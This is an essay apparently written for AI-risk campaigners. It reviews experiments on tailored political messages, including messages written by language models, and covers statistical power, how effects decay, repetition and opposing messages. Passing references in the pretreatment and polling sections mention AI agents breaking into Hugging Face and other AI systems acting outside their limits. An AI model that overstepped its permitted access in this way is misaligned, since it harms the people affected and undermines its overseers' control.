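1. More than 23,000 people watched one of many video advertisements for an immigration bill or for universal basic income, or received only basic information about the policy. This showed how well each advertisement worked with different kinds of people.
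2. More than 5,000 new people then took part in simulated campaigns. Some saw the advertisement that had done best overall, some saw one chosen at random, and some saw the one that a machine-learning model predicted would work best for a person like them. A control group again received only the basic information.

Targeting people by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best advertisement. This is a demanding comparison, because a campaign that doesn't target people would also pick its best advertisement. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

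These results are compatible with small, similar effects across groups. If the best single advertisement raised support by 2 points, a 70% improvement from targeting would bring the effect to 3.4 points.

Microtargeting, which tailors messages to several pieces of personal data, did no better than tailoring them to just one. This may be partly because four characteristics with two values each divide people into 16 types, leaving the model far less evidence about which advertisement works best for each type. The model could therefore miss small but real differences between types.

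A second argument for tailoring comes from moral psychology. Moral reframing means defending a policy with values the audience already holds, even if the policy's supporters usually appeal to different ones. Environmental campaigners, for example, tend to talk about harm. In 2013, the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that describing pollution as a contamination of something pure, a concern that matters more to conservatives, removed most of the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. Later experiments have generally supported moral reframing, with several exceptions. By the same reasoning, a campaign might talk to conservatives about AI companies coming between parents and their children, and to liberals about unaccountable corporate power.

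Willer has since worked on a much larger test of climate messages, described in Stanford GSB's *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*. He, Neil Malhotra and colleagues ran a megastudy, one large experiment that tests many messages against the same outcomes, and reported it in *Nature Climate Change*. Jan Voelkel led the study, which covered the ten most-cited strategies for talking about climate change. According to *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, an online digest of persuasion research, six of the messages moved several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. Only 12 of 90 tests found a significant difference between supporters of different parties.

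The digest treats the last result as evidence against tailoring, and it does count against the view that Republicans need an entirely different climate message. But if no party differences existed, 90 tests would still produce four or five significant results on average, so 12 may mean that a few differences were real. Whether those few matter depends on their size and on whether any of them changed which message ranked first, and a count of significant results shows neither. These figures are also second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the flat-tax or canvassing results.

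### Messages that language models write for one person

Writing a separate advertisement for every kind of voter used to be expensive. A language model can now do it in seconds, and several research groups have tested whether these tailored advertisements are more persuasive.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, collected participants' demographic and political details. For one group, OpenAI's GPT-4 used these details to write each person a message of about 200 words in real time. A second group received a message that GPT-4 had written to be as persuasive as possible without any information about the reader. A third received messages tailored to someone with different characteristics. The table shows the effect of each kind of message, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

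| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Not tailored | Tailored to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Tailoring did significantly worse than the general message on China and NATO, and made no significant difference on the other two issues. On average it did 1.4 points worse. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. An average advantage of more than about 14% is therefore unlikely for these issues and this way of using GPT-4. Giving GPT-4 more personal details didn't clearly help either. Each extra detail added an estimated 0.13 points, which could easily have been chance.

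Participants noticed the tailoring. Those who received a message written for them were about 4 percentage points more likely to say it would appeal most to someone somewhat like themselves. But they were no more persuaded, so a campaign that judged the messages by how well they seemed to fit their readers would have wrongly concluded that tailoring made them more persuasive.

The contrast with the 70% advantage that Tappin and colleagues found is probably due in large part to how each study chose its messages. Their model had data on which advertisements had already worked with similar people, while GPT-4 had to predict what a person of a certain age, party and religion would find convincing. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its predictions may have been wrong, or that it may have reduced varied groups to stereotypes that put readers off. They also consider the possibility that the best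 arguments on these issues depend little on who is reading. Communications staff who write a "conservative version" of an advertisement from intuition are making much the same kind of prediction as GPT-4.

Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as conclusive, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested only GPT-4, with one set of instructions, and they expected later models or methods to do better. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so this caution matters more now.

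Later results are mixed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages from a language model shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but customised messages and interactive conversations were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalising charity appeals with a model raised more money in one study but not in another. The researchers suspect that the messages' creators and recipients were better matched in the successful study. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A campaign that buys unreliable data about its audience could therefore lose money by tailoring its messages, even if accurate tailoring works.

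More favourable evidence comes from advertisements written to suit the reader's personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports small advantages for them in four studies. In the researchers' simulation, matching the advertisement to the reader would move an extra 2,490 people out of 100,000 past the midpoint of a five-point scale, which measured how persuasive people found the advertisement, not whether their views changed. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that pop-up warnings didn't remove this advantage. That suggests the preference for matched advertisements is robust, though it doesn't show how much they change political views.

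*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 out-persuaded human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. GPT-4 might have won without that information, so researchers have to compare the same model with and without it to isolate the effect of tailoring. Few have done so. Among the studies it reviewed, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one that explicitly personalised messages.

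### Why differences between groups are hard to detect

Many experiments find no significant difference between groups simply because they are too small. Suppose N people take part in an experiment, half of them read a message, and answers have a standard deviation of 1. The estimated effect then has a standard error of

2 / √N

Now suppose half the participants are liberals and half are conservatives. Each group has only N/2 people, so the effect within each group has a standard error of 2/√(N/2), which is about 1.4 times as large. The difference between the groups' effects combines the errors of both, and its standard error is

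√(8/N + 8/N) = 4 / √N

The difference between groups is twice as uncertain as the overall effect. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference between groups as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect, and detecting a difference half as large takes about 16 times.

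| What the experiment has to detect | Effect in each group | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| An overall effect of 0.10 SD | 0.10 and 0.10 | 3,200 |
| A difference between groups of 0.10 SD | 0.15 and 0.05 | 12,800 |
| A difference between groups of 0.05 SD | 0.125 and 0.075 | 51,200 |

In the last row, the message works two-thirds better in one group than in the other, but almost no message test would detect the difference. If one group makes up only a tenth of the sample, the required sample sizes nearly triple.

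Tailoring requires an even finer comparison when the drafts are of similar quality. In the earlier example, the jobs draft was one point better among liberals and one point worse among conservatives. The campaign would need nearly 80,000 readers to show that the gap between the drafts differs by group. Even a significant result would leave some doubt about whether each group prefers a different draft, because the same draft could be better in both groups by different amounts.

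A small test is a poor basis for giving each group whichever draft did better with that group. If 400 people read each draft, 200 from each group, the campaign would choose the truly better draft for a group about 58% of the time. Its tailored advertisements would raise support by an average of 2.58 points, compared with 2.5 for a single draft, so it would gain 0.08 points instead of the half-point it hoped for.

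Researchers can also find differences that aren't real, because if they divide people in enough ways, some groups will seem to respond differently by chance. Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether the effect of tailored messages differed by gender, education, party, political engagement, religion or age. They found a difference only for age, where people aged 46 or older were more persuaded than younger people. If none of the six characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four. The age finding is worth testing again, but it isn't yet a good reason for a campaign to write special messages for older voters.

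### What this means for audiences on AI

The AI experiments described so far had little chance of detecting the differences that would justify tailoring. Even Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, with about 1,200 people per group, could reliably detect a difference in a message's effect between two equally large parties only if it was at least about 0.23 SD, or 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. For Social Change Lab's British trial, the minimum would be about 0.38 SD, or 19 points, if it had eight groups. Failing to find party differences in studies of this size wouldn't show that people respond alike.

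The existing audience studies don't show that people respond differently either. Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation divide the public into segments and recommend concentrating on people who are both worried about AI and inclined to take civic action. That is advice about whom to reach, and it doesn't imply that these people need their own message. It could be sound even if a message changed everyone's views equally, because a small change may be enough to make someone act who was already close to doing so.

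The Seismic rankings for different groups are more relevant to the question because they compare several themes within each group. Most groups ranked the themes in a similar order, which if anything favours a single message. Adults aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk higher than most groups did, but they make up roughly a ninth of American adults, so the survey probably included only about 120 of them.

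The objections Engagious heard also differed. Conservatives were wary of regulation in general, while some liberals had doubts about enforcement. A campaign could write a script for each group, or a single script that names a specific duty for AI companies and explains who would enforce it. The single script is better unless a change made for one group annoys the other, because the campaign doesn't have to work out who is watching. Engagious also settled on a single script.

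*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes the bolder claim that a message which motivates one group leaves another unmoved. Coppock's experiments make that unlikely if the claim is about changing the views of different parties' supporters, because a decent argument moves both sides a little in nearly all such comparisons. The claim is more plausible for willingness to act, or for groups that differ in what they already know. The shifts at Soares's Harvard talk were largest among newcomers to the subject, which is weak evidence that prior knowledge matters. They fit Mutz's point that some people have already heard an argument that is new to others, and they suggest that campaigners should compare newcomers with people who follow AI before comparing liberals with conservatives.

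For now, a campaign on AI risk has good reason to start with one message for everyone. Arguments on many other issues have moved opposing groups in the same direction, and nothing about AI makes backlash especially likely. Tailoring by a single characteristic may still bring a worthwhile gain, as it did for Tappin and colleagues, but they used data from more than 23,000 people to choose their advertisements. Without a similar test, a campaign would mostly be guessing which message works best for each group.

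The general finding is least secure where party politics is involved. Coppock's hypothesis covers arguments without group cues, and it may suit AI today because voters have had less time to learn which position belongs to their party. That can change, as it did with abortion, on which the two parties once held nearly the same views. If leading politicians adopt opposite positions on AI, a bill's sponsor could matter more than whether a message stresses jobs or extinction, and some frames could themselves become group cues. Campaigns could watch for this by randomly attributing the same message to a Democrat, a Republican or no one, and repeating the experiment as the parties' positions develop.

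## How effects change with time, repetition and opposing messages

A campaign may run its advertisement in spring but need public support in autumn, when legislators vote on a law. By then people may have forgotten the advertisement, seen it twenty more times or heard an opponent's reply. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Johanna asked their questions straight after people had read about AI risk, so their results can't show which texts would still affect people's views in autumn.

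### What a follow-up survey measures

Decay is the shrinking of a treatment effect over time after exposure. Researchers measure it by surveying the treated and control groups again days or weeks later, without repeating the message. In an invented example, 53% of people who have just read a draft message support a law, compared with 49% of the control group. A month later, the figures are 51% and 50%. The effect has fallen by 3 points, from 4 to 1. Two of those points come from lower support among the draft's readers, and one comes from higher support in the control group, whose members may have met the same argument in the news. A campaign that looked only at the gap between the groups would overestimate how much its readers had forgotten.

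Some people never answer the follow-up survey, and their absence can make a message seem to have a lasting effect or hide a real one. Suppose a message has no lasting effect, so half of the 1,000 people in each group support the law after a month. In the control group, 350 supporters and 350 opponents answer the survey. In the treated group, 350 supporters answer but only 300 opponents do, because the message irritated some opponents. Support among those who answer is 50% in the control group and 54% in the treated group, so the message appears to have a lasting effect of 4 points.

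If 70% of one group and 65% of the other returned for the follow-up survey, researchers should suspect that the message affected who came back. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a message could drive away some opponents and keep an equal number of supporters who would otherwise have left. Researchers can also check whether the people who returned in each group had given similar answers before the message. They should recalculate the day-one effect using only the people who came back, because a change in who answers can look like the effect fading.

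Follow-ups also require more participants from the start. By the 16/d² rule, 400 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.20 SD on day one. If half the effect fades, detecting the remaining 0.10 SD takes 1,600 people per group. If only 69% return, researchers have to recruit about 2,300 per group. A smaller study could miss the remaining effect, so a nonsignificant result after a month doesn't show that the effect is gone.

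### How the leading message can fall behind

The simplest description of decay borrows the idea of a half-life from physics:

effect after t days = starting effect × (1/2)^(t/h)

Here h is the half-life, the number of days an effect takes to halve. Suppose a draft about jobs raises support for a law by 6 points with a half-life of 10 days, and a draft about extinction raises it by 4 points with a half-life of 30 days. The jobs effect might fade faster because the draft mostly reminds people of a worry they already had, while the extinction draft tells some readers something new. These numbers are invented, and the half-lives could just as easily be reversed.

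| Days since reading | Effect of the jobs draft | Effect of the extinction draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |

After about nine days, the extinction draft has a larger effect than the jobs draft. The campaign should use the jobs draft if legislators vote this week, but the extinction draft has more than twice the effect if they vote in a month. A single-exposure experiment would favour the jobs draft in both cases.

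The formula assumes that an effect keeps halving at the same rate until almost nothing remains. Some effects fall quickly and then level off, which requires an extra term:

effect after t days = lasting part + fading part × (1/2)^(t/h)

Researchers who measure an effect only on day one and day thirty can't tell which of two formulas describes how it changes over time, because either can fit two measurements. They need at least three, and few message tests have that many.

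### Advertisements whose effects faded within days

The best-known evidence of fast decay comes from Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with about $2 million of his television and radio advertising. The researchers randomly assigned start dates to 18 media markets during three weeks in January and also varied how much television advertising each market received. Interviewers telephoned voters every day and asked which candidate they preferred, without mentioning the advertisements.

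The researchers measured advertising in gross rating points. At 1,000 rating points in a week, the average viewer sees about ten advertisements. According to figures quoted by Washington Monthly (2012), each 1,000 rating points raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points in the week the advertisements ran. A week later, the estimated effect was −0.17 percentage points. The researchers found no sign of a lasting effect, though with only 18 randomised markets they could have missed a small one.

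J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* puts the cost of a week of advertising at the highest volume at about $3 million, or less than $5 for each voter persuaded. That low price is misleading because the effect vanished long before the primary election in March.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated half-lives by comparing the amount of advertising in different places with voters' preferences. In the 2000 presidential election, the half-life was about four days. At that rate, about 30% of an effect remains after a week and less than 1% after a month. But they also found a small effect that lasted at least six weeks. A four-day half-life can't explain that, so the formula with a lasting part fits better.

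In the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House, advertisements had larger immediate effects than in the presidential race, but less of the effect lasted. Its half-life was only one to two days, and the researchers couldn't detect any lasting effect. These estimates are less reliable than those from the Texas experiment because the candidates, not the researchers, decided where to advertise.

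An effect that lasts only a few days can still win votes if the advertisements run shortly before the election. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern in county voting results from 2000, which suggests that people acted on short-lived preferences when election day came soon enough. About half of the advertising effect that remained on election day came from the final week. A campaign for an AI law can't time its advertisements as easily, because legislators may postpone a vote or negotiate for a year.

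Advertisements about issues are closer to what such a campaign would run. In *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest groups' television advertisements about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. They surveyed voters while the advertisements were running, one day after they stopped or three days after. The surveys appeared to be unrelated to the advertisements, so voters had little reason to guess what the researchers hoped to hear. Three of the four advertisements had minimal influence on opinion, and the effect of the fourth disappeared within a day.

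### Newspaper articles whose effects lasted a month

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found much slower decay. They randomly assigned 3,571 Mechanical Turk workers to read one of five op-eds arguing for libertarian positions, or none, and surveyed them immediately and again after 10 and 30 days. One op-ed was Rand Paul's flat-tax article, and the others were about rail spending, climate change, veterans' health care and Wall Street.

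On average, an op-ed moved opinion on its subject by 0.52 SD immediately after reading, according to the article's later *Errata*. About half of the effect remained after 10 days. The researchers expected it to keep shrinking, but after 30 days it was about the same size, roughly 0.26 SD. If they had stopped at 10 days and assumed that the effect would keep halving every 10 days, they would have predicted about 0.07 SD at 30 days, about a quarter of the measured effect.

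Dropout probably doesn't explain this result. Among participants, 84% answered the first follow-up and 69% answered the second. Return rates didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.10 and p = 0.61). To measure decay, Coppock and colleagues used only people who had answered all three surveys, so every estimate came from the same people. They still had to assume that the op-eds didn't affect which people returned.

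The lasting effects are also evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, because doing so a month later would require remembering which op-ed they had read and which answers it supported. The researchers also gave a random half of the participants in the first follow-up a distracting task, to make it harder to repeat their earlier answers from memory.

The effect in Chen and colleagues' chatbot experiment lasted for a time between those of the op-eds and the television advertisements. About 5 of the original 13 points (38%) remained after five weeks. If the effect decayed at a constant rate, its half-life was about 25 days, and only about 1 point would remain after three months. If it fell to 5 points in the first week and then stayed there, 5 points would remain after three months. One follow-up can't distinguish these possibilities. The result does show that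 a persuasive conversation with a language model can affect views weeks later, although about a third of the participants didn't answer the second survey.

### What separates lasting effects from fleeting ones

Coppock and colleagues suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind, which psychologists call priming, and also gives readers information. They suggest that the priming wears off within days but the information stays. This would explain why the effect fell by half and then levelled off. It would also explain the Texas result, since viewers learned little from Perry's main advertisement, which showed landscapes and ordinary Texans while he talked about his pride in the state. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the unexpected result, and they didn't test it by varying how much information the op-eds contained.

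Other evidence suggests that information isn't enough to make effects last. Viewers remembered a fact from one of the four interest-group advertisements, but none of the advertisements changed opinion for more than about a day. The effects of newspaper articles about science, which are full of information, can fade too. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) surveyed Americans four times about climate change, with 2,898 people taking part in the last survey. Science articles immediately made people's beliefs more accurate and increased support for government action, including among Republicans, but both effects faded.

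How long a message's effect lasts may depend more on how hard people think about the message than on what it contains. Hill and colleagues distinguish two ways of forming an opinion. Some people judge each message as it arrives and update a running assessment, which can survive after they have forgotten the message. Others form an opinion only when asked, using whatever they remember, so a message stops affecting their answer once they forget it. Hill and colleagues think most people treat political messages in the second, less careful way.

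In an experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman on urban growth, strong arguments changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later. The new opinions lasted only among a small group who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think things through. This doesn't prove that careful thinking made the opinions last, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to enjoy thinking. The result does fit the op-ed experiment, in which people spent two to four minutes reading as part of a paid survey. A voter who glances at the same op-ed on a phone might forget it as quickly as a Texas viewer forgot Perry's advertisement. If so, forced exposure would exaggerate how long an effect lasts as well as how large it is.

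The effects of some advertising appear to have lasted much longer. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports the effects of climate change advertisements 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after launch. For one set of advertisements, the odds that people held an accurate belief about the speed of climate change were about 2.25 times as high in the treated group as in the comparison group across those dates. For another, the odds of supporting investment in green energy were about 3.5 times as high. A third set had no significant effect, which the researchers attribute to a badly worded question. These were quasi-experiments, which lack full random assignment, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. The researchers also counted days from the launch, so if people were still seeing the advertisements months later, some of the apparent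 persistence came from repetition.

For AI risk, these findings give a campaign a reason to test explanations against reminders. A vivid reminder that a machine could escape human control may have a large effect that fades within hours, while a duller explanation of how companies test their systems may have a smaller effect that lasts. A campaign could write both kinds of text for each frame, randomly assign people to read one, and survey them again after 10 and 30 days. If it tested only one text per frame, it might conclude that the effects of extinction messages fade faster than those of jobs messages, when the difference actually came from how much each text explained.

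### What repetition adds

A campaign can counter fading effects by repeating its message. Suppose people see the message once a week, each showing adds 3 points, and the effect halves every four days, as it does for presidential advertising. About 30% of the effect remains when the next showing arrives. After several weeks, the total peaks at about 4.3 points after each showing and falls to about 1.3 points just before the next, and it stays in that range only while the campaign keeps paying for weekly showings.

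With a half-life of 30 days, the same arithmetic gives a peak of about 20 points. That is too high to expect from a campaign, because the calculation assumes the twentieth showing persuades as many people as the first. By then, the people who were easiest to persuade have already changed their views, and others have stopped paying attention.

Experiments on repetition have had mixed results. In a framing experiment with 1,324 people, repeating a frame did not systematically strengthen its effect, although a second exposure could do so if it came soon after the first. In an experiment on health care policy, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) found that when people could choose their own information, as they usually can outside a study, they held on to the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later ones. Repeating the early frame several times had the same effect.

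These findings may concern different effects. Repeating a frame might not shift an opinion any further but could still make it harder for an opponent to shift it back. A campaign that measures only support for its law after each showing would miss that benefit. To detect it, the campaign would have to show some people an opposing message afterwards and check whether opinions changed less among those who had seen its own message more times.

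There is some direct evidence that repetition can protect people in this way. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports tests of inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading argument before they meet it. In one of the studies, participants read a warning, then read misinformation about climate change either immediately or about 10 or 30 days later. Some read the warning again on day 10. The researchers conclude that such boosters make the protection last longer by refreshing people's memory.

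Repetition also helps opponents. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) found that people who accept climate science rated a claim as more likely to be true if they had seen it before (*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*). The increase was similar for scientific and sceptical claims, though these participants still believed the scientific ones more. Repeatedly quoting the claim that AI risk is science fiction, even to rebut it, might therefore make it more believable.

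### When the other side replies

A serious proposal to regulate AI will meet organised opposition. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments in which people received opposing messages in different sequences. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the messages instead gave more weight to what they had heard first.

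The half-life formula alone can produce this advantage for the latest message. Suppose two opposing messages each move opinion by 4 points, with a half-life of 10 days. If people receive both at once, the net effect is zero. If they receive the campaign's message first and the opponent's 30 days later, the campaign's effect has shrunk to half a point by the time the opponent's message moves opinion 4 points the other way, so the campaign ends 3.5 points behind. Reversing the order puts it 3.5 points ahead.

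The advantage of speaking last conflicts with Druckman, Fein and Leeper's finding that the first frame has the most influence. The difference may come from who controls what people read next. Researchers can show everyone an opposing message, but people who choose their own reading can avoid it. Someone who first hears about AI risk from a trusted podcast may go on to choose similar podcasts, but may also see an industry-funded advertisement during a football match without choosing to. A campaign would need to know how its audience gets information to judge whether speaking first or last is better.

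Nyhan and colleagues' experiment let them separate the effect of time from the effect of opposition. In the second and third surveys, according to The Independent's *Scientific coverage of climate crisis can change minds, but only fleetingly*, participants read another science article, a sceptical opinion piece, an article about the parties' disagreement or something unrelated. In the fourth, they only answered questions. The responses of people who had read unrelated articles showed how far the effects faded without an opposing argument. The sceptical pieces eroded the effects further, but coverage of the partisan disagreement did not. This suggests that arguments against a campaign's claims are more likely to weaken its effects than news that politicians disagree about them.

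*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* tested opposing messages on 2,167 people. A statement that nearly all climate scientists agree raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points, while a message disputing the agreement lowered them by 9 points on its own. When people read both, the opposing message cancelled the gain, although adding the two separate effects would have predicted a rise of about 11 points. A campaign therefore can't predict the combined effect of opposing messages by testing each one separately and adding the results.

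A later study, *The gateway (mis)belief model*, found a smaller loss. In its first experiment, everyone first read a message about scientific agreement. Those who then read misinformation put the agreement at about 83%, compared with 90% among those who didn't. Their support for climate action was also slightly lower, by 0.17 points, but that difference was not statistically significant, and only about 200 people took part. Like the headlines about AI threatening humanity, these messages had their clearest effect on the belief they addressed.

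Advocates of AI regulation have less evidence of their own, since AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see the objections in its survey. A better test would randomly assign people to read the campaign's draft, an opponent's reply, both or neither. If the campaign has two drafts, it should test each against the best reply an opponent could write to that draft. A claim that AI will destroy most jobs might persuade more people than a modest claim when each is tested alone, but fewer when readers also see a good reply from an economist.

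### Testing a frame that is already in the news

Before entering a study, participants may have already seen messages similar to those being tested. This earlier exposure, called pretreatment, can hide or shrink the measured effect. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, Druckman and Leeper (2012) criticize researchers for paying little attention to it. They controlled participants' earlier exposure in one study and relied on naturally occurring exposure in another, and concluded that pretreatment can change an experiment's results.

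Suppose a draft message about losing control of AI raises support for a law by 6 points among people who have never heard the argument, and has no effect on anyone who has. A draft about jobs raises support by 4 points among people new to its argument, and also has no effect on the rest. If 20% of the public have already heard each argument, a test would measure an average effect of 4.8 points for the loss-of-control draft and 3.2 for the jobs draft. Then an AI system attacks a company, and after months of coverage 75% of the public have heard the loss-of-control argument. A new test would measure an effect of only 1.5 points for that draft, and still 3.2 for the jobs draft.

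Both tests correctly measure what one more message would do at the time. The campaign would be right to switch its next advertisement to jobs, but not to conclude that losing control of AI is a weak frame, because in this example the frame has already persuaded many people through the news. The control group has heard it too, so comparing the two groups subtracts the frame's past success from the result.

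Studies from different years are hard to compare because public awareness of AI risk changes. The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed people in early 2023, when few of them thought of AI as a possible cause of extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in the first half of 2024. By October 2026, people had heard about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and about heads of AI companies calling for a slower pace. The same headlines could now have a smaller effect because readers already know the story, or a larger one because recent events make it believable.

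Fast decay limits how far pretreatment can explain a disappointing result. If a frame's effect vanishes within days, a burst of news in July is unlikely to explain why the same frame has little effect in October. A campaign can't reasonably claim that its own message will last for months but that earlier news coverage has left no trace, or the reverse. Hill and colleagues suggest that old messages can still matter when individual effects are short, because a steady flow of communication sustains those effects. AI has been in the news often enough for this to be plausible, though most participants in Engagious' dial tests had missed even the Hugging Face incident.

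Researchers can ask people what they have already heard about AI risk before showing them a message, then compare its effect on newcomers with its effect on everyone else. But people who follow AI news also differ in age, education and interest in politics, so this comparison gives only weak evidence about pretreatment, the effect of earlier exposure to similar messages. Repeating the same randomised test every few months is more informative. If support rises in the control group but stays the same among people who read the message, news coverage has probably already persuaded people as the message would have. If support stays the same in the control group but falls among readers, pretreatment is a poor explanation, and the message may have lost credibility or begun to bore people.

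### What opinion polls add

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. The Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI systems acted outside their limits happened between the two polls. The similar results are not enough to show that real events have no effect on public opinion, or that advertisements about extinction would have none either.

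The series can't support that conclusion, because nobody knows what voters would have said without the incidents. Concern might otherwise have fallen as people grew used to chatbots. Voters also heard about AI's scientific successes, about jobs and about competition with China, and President Trump argued against slowing down. Any of these could have offset the effect of the incidents. Concern may also have jumped in July and returned to its old level by October, a change that two polls 14 months apart would miss.

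Polls this far apart can also miss changes of the size that messages usually produce. If each poll included 1,000 voters, the margin of error on the change between them would be about 4 points either way, so a lasting increase of 2 or 3 points, a respectable result for a campaign, could easily go undetected. The question can also miss changes in how much voters think about the risk. A voter who thought in 2025 that AI could conceivably get out of control, and now thinks about it every week, gives the same answer both times.

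If the news had already persuaded many people that AI could escape human control, more people should have said so in October than 14 months earlier. The figure stayed flat, which is weak evidence against blaming pretreatment when a new message about loss of control performs badly. The evidence is weak because other news may have had the opposite effect, and because much of the pretreatment could have happened before August 2025.

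Other recent polls asked different questions and also found widespread worry. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes an AP-NORC survey in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. The 64% in the AP-NORC survey and the 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll can't be read as a 2-point rise, because the first question was about speed and the second about danger.

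In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of respondents already wanted the government to act on human control of AI, and almost the same share wanted it to act on workers' jobs. Advocates of either frame can therefore claim that the public agrees with them, but a message on either subject could win over at most the remaining fifth. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Like other gaps in opinion, this difference is not by itself a reason to give the parties different messages.

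A pollster could learn more by repeating a randomised test in an ordinary monthly survey. Randomly chosen respondents would read a paragraph about either jobs or losing control of AI before answering the questions on regulation. The rest would answer the usual survey, so the existing series would continue. With a few thousand respondents a month, each monthly estimate would be rough, but a year of estimates could show whether either paragraph's effect had shrunk as the news changed.

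## From survey answers to action outside the survey

Telling a pollster that the government should control AI takes about five seconds. A campaign for an AI law eventually needs some people to do more, such as sign a petition, donate, make a phone call or vote. Researchers can measure four kinds of outcome, which require very different amounts of time, effort or money from the respondent.

| Outcome | Example | What it costs the respondent |
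|---|---|---|
| Stated view | Agreeing that AI companies need a licence | A few seconds |
| Stated intention | Saying "I would phone my representative" | A few seconds, since nobody checks |
| Cheap action inside a survey | Clicking a petition link, or giving away part of a possible bonus | A click, or a small chance of ending up with less money |
| Action in ordinary life | Phoning, marching, donating, changing a vote | Time, money and some nerve, on a day when nobody is paying |

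Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, cite a survey in which 28% of registered voters said they would be willing to contact government officials about climate change, but only 8% said they had done so in the past year. Some of the others may not have had an occasion yet, but a campaign that counted every willing person as a caller would expect more than three times as many calls as it received.

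Donating real money in a survey can also cost participants less than it appears to. Page and colleagues let participants give away any part of an $80 bonus, but only one of nearly 5,900 participants would win it, so the control group's average pledge of about $15 cost each person a quarter of a cent in expectation. Such a pledge is still better evidence than a stated intention, because the winner does lose the money, but it is weaker evidence than a donation from someone's own bank account.

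A message can change fewer actions than survey answers even if it motivates everyone equally. It changes a person's answer or action only if they were already close to changing it, and many people are undecided about a law while few are close to phoning anyone about it. For example, support might rise from 50% to 55% while the share who call rises from 1% to 1.1%. Both are increases of a tenth, but the campaign gains one caller for every fifty new supporters.

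An effect can also change direction. A frightening message might make people want a law more but doubt that a phone call would help pass it.

### Frames that change attitudes more than behaviour

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on citizens' attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people encountered competing frames.

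This is hard to reconcile with *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which found that the gap between two versions of a message is much the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If the typical gap in that review is small even for attitudes, it could not shrink much for behaviour. Amsalem and Zoizner's review more closely matches the situation of a campaign choosing between political frames, and it gives reason to doubt that a frame that does better on attitudes will also produce more signatures or calls.

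Both reviews combine experiments that may have differed in many ways besides the outcome they measured, such as the subject or the participants. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring several outcomes in the same experiment.

### Eleven climate strategies and four outcomes

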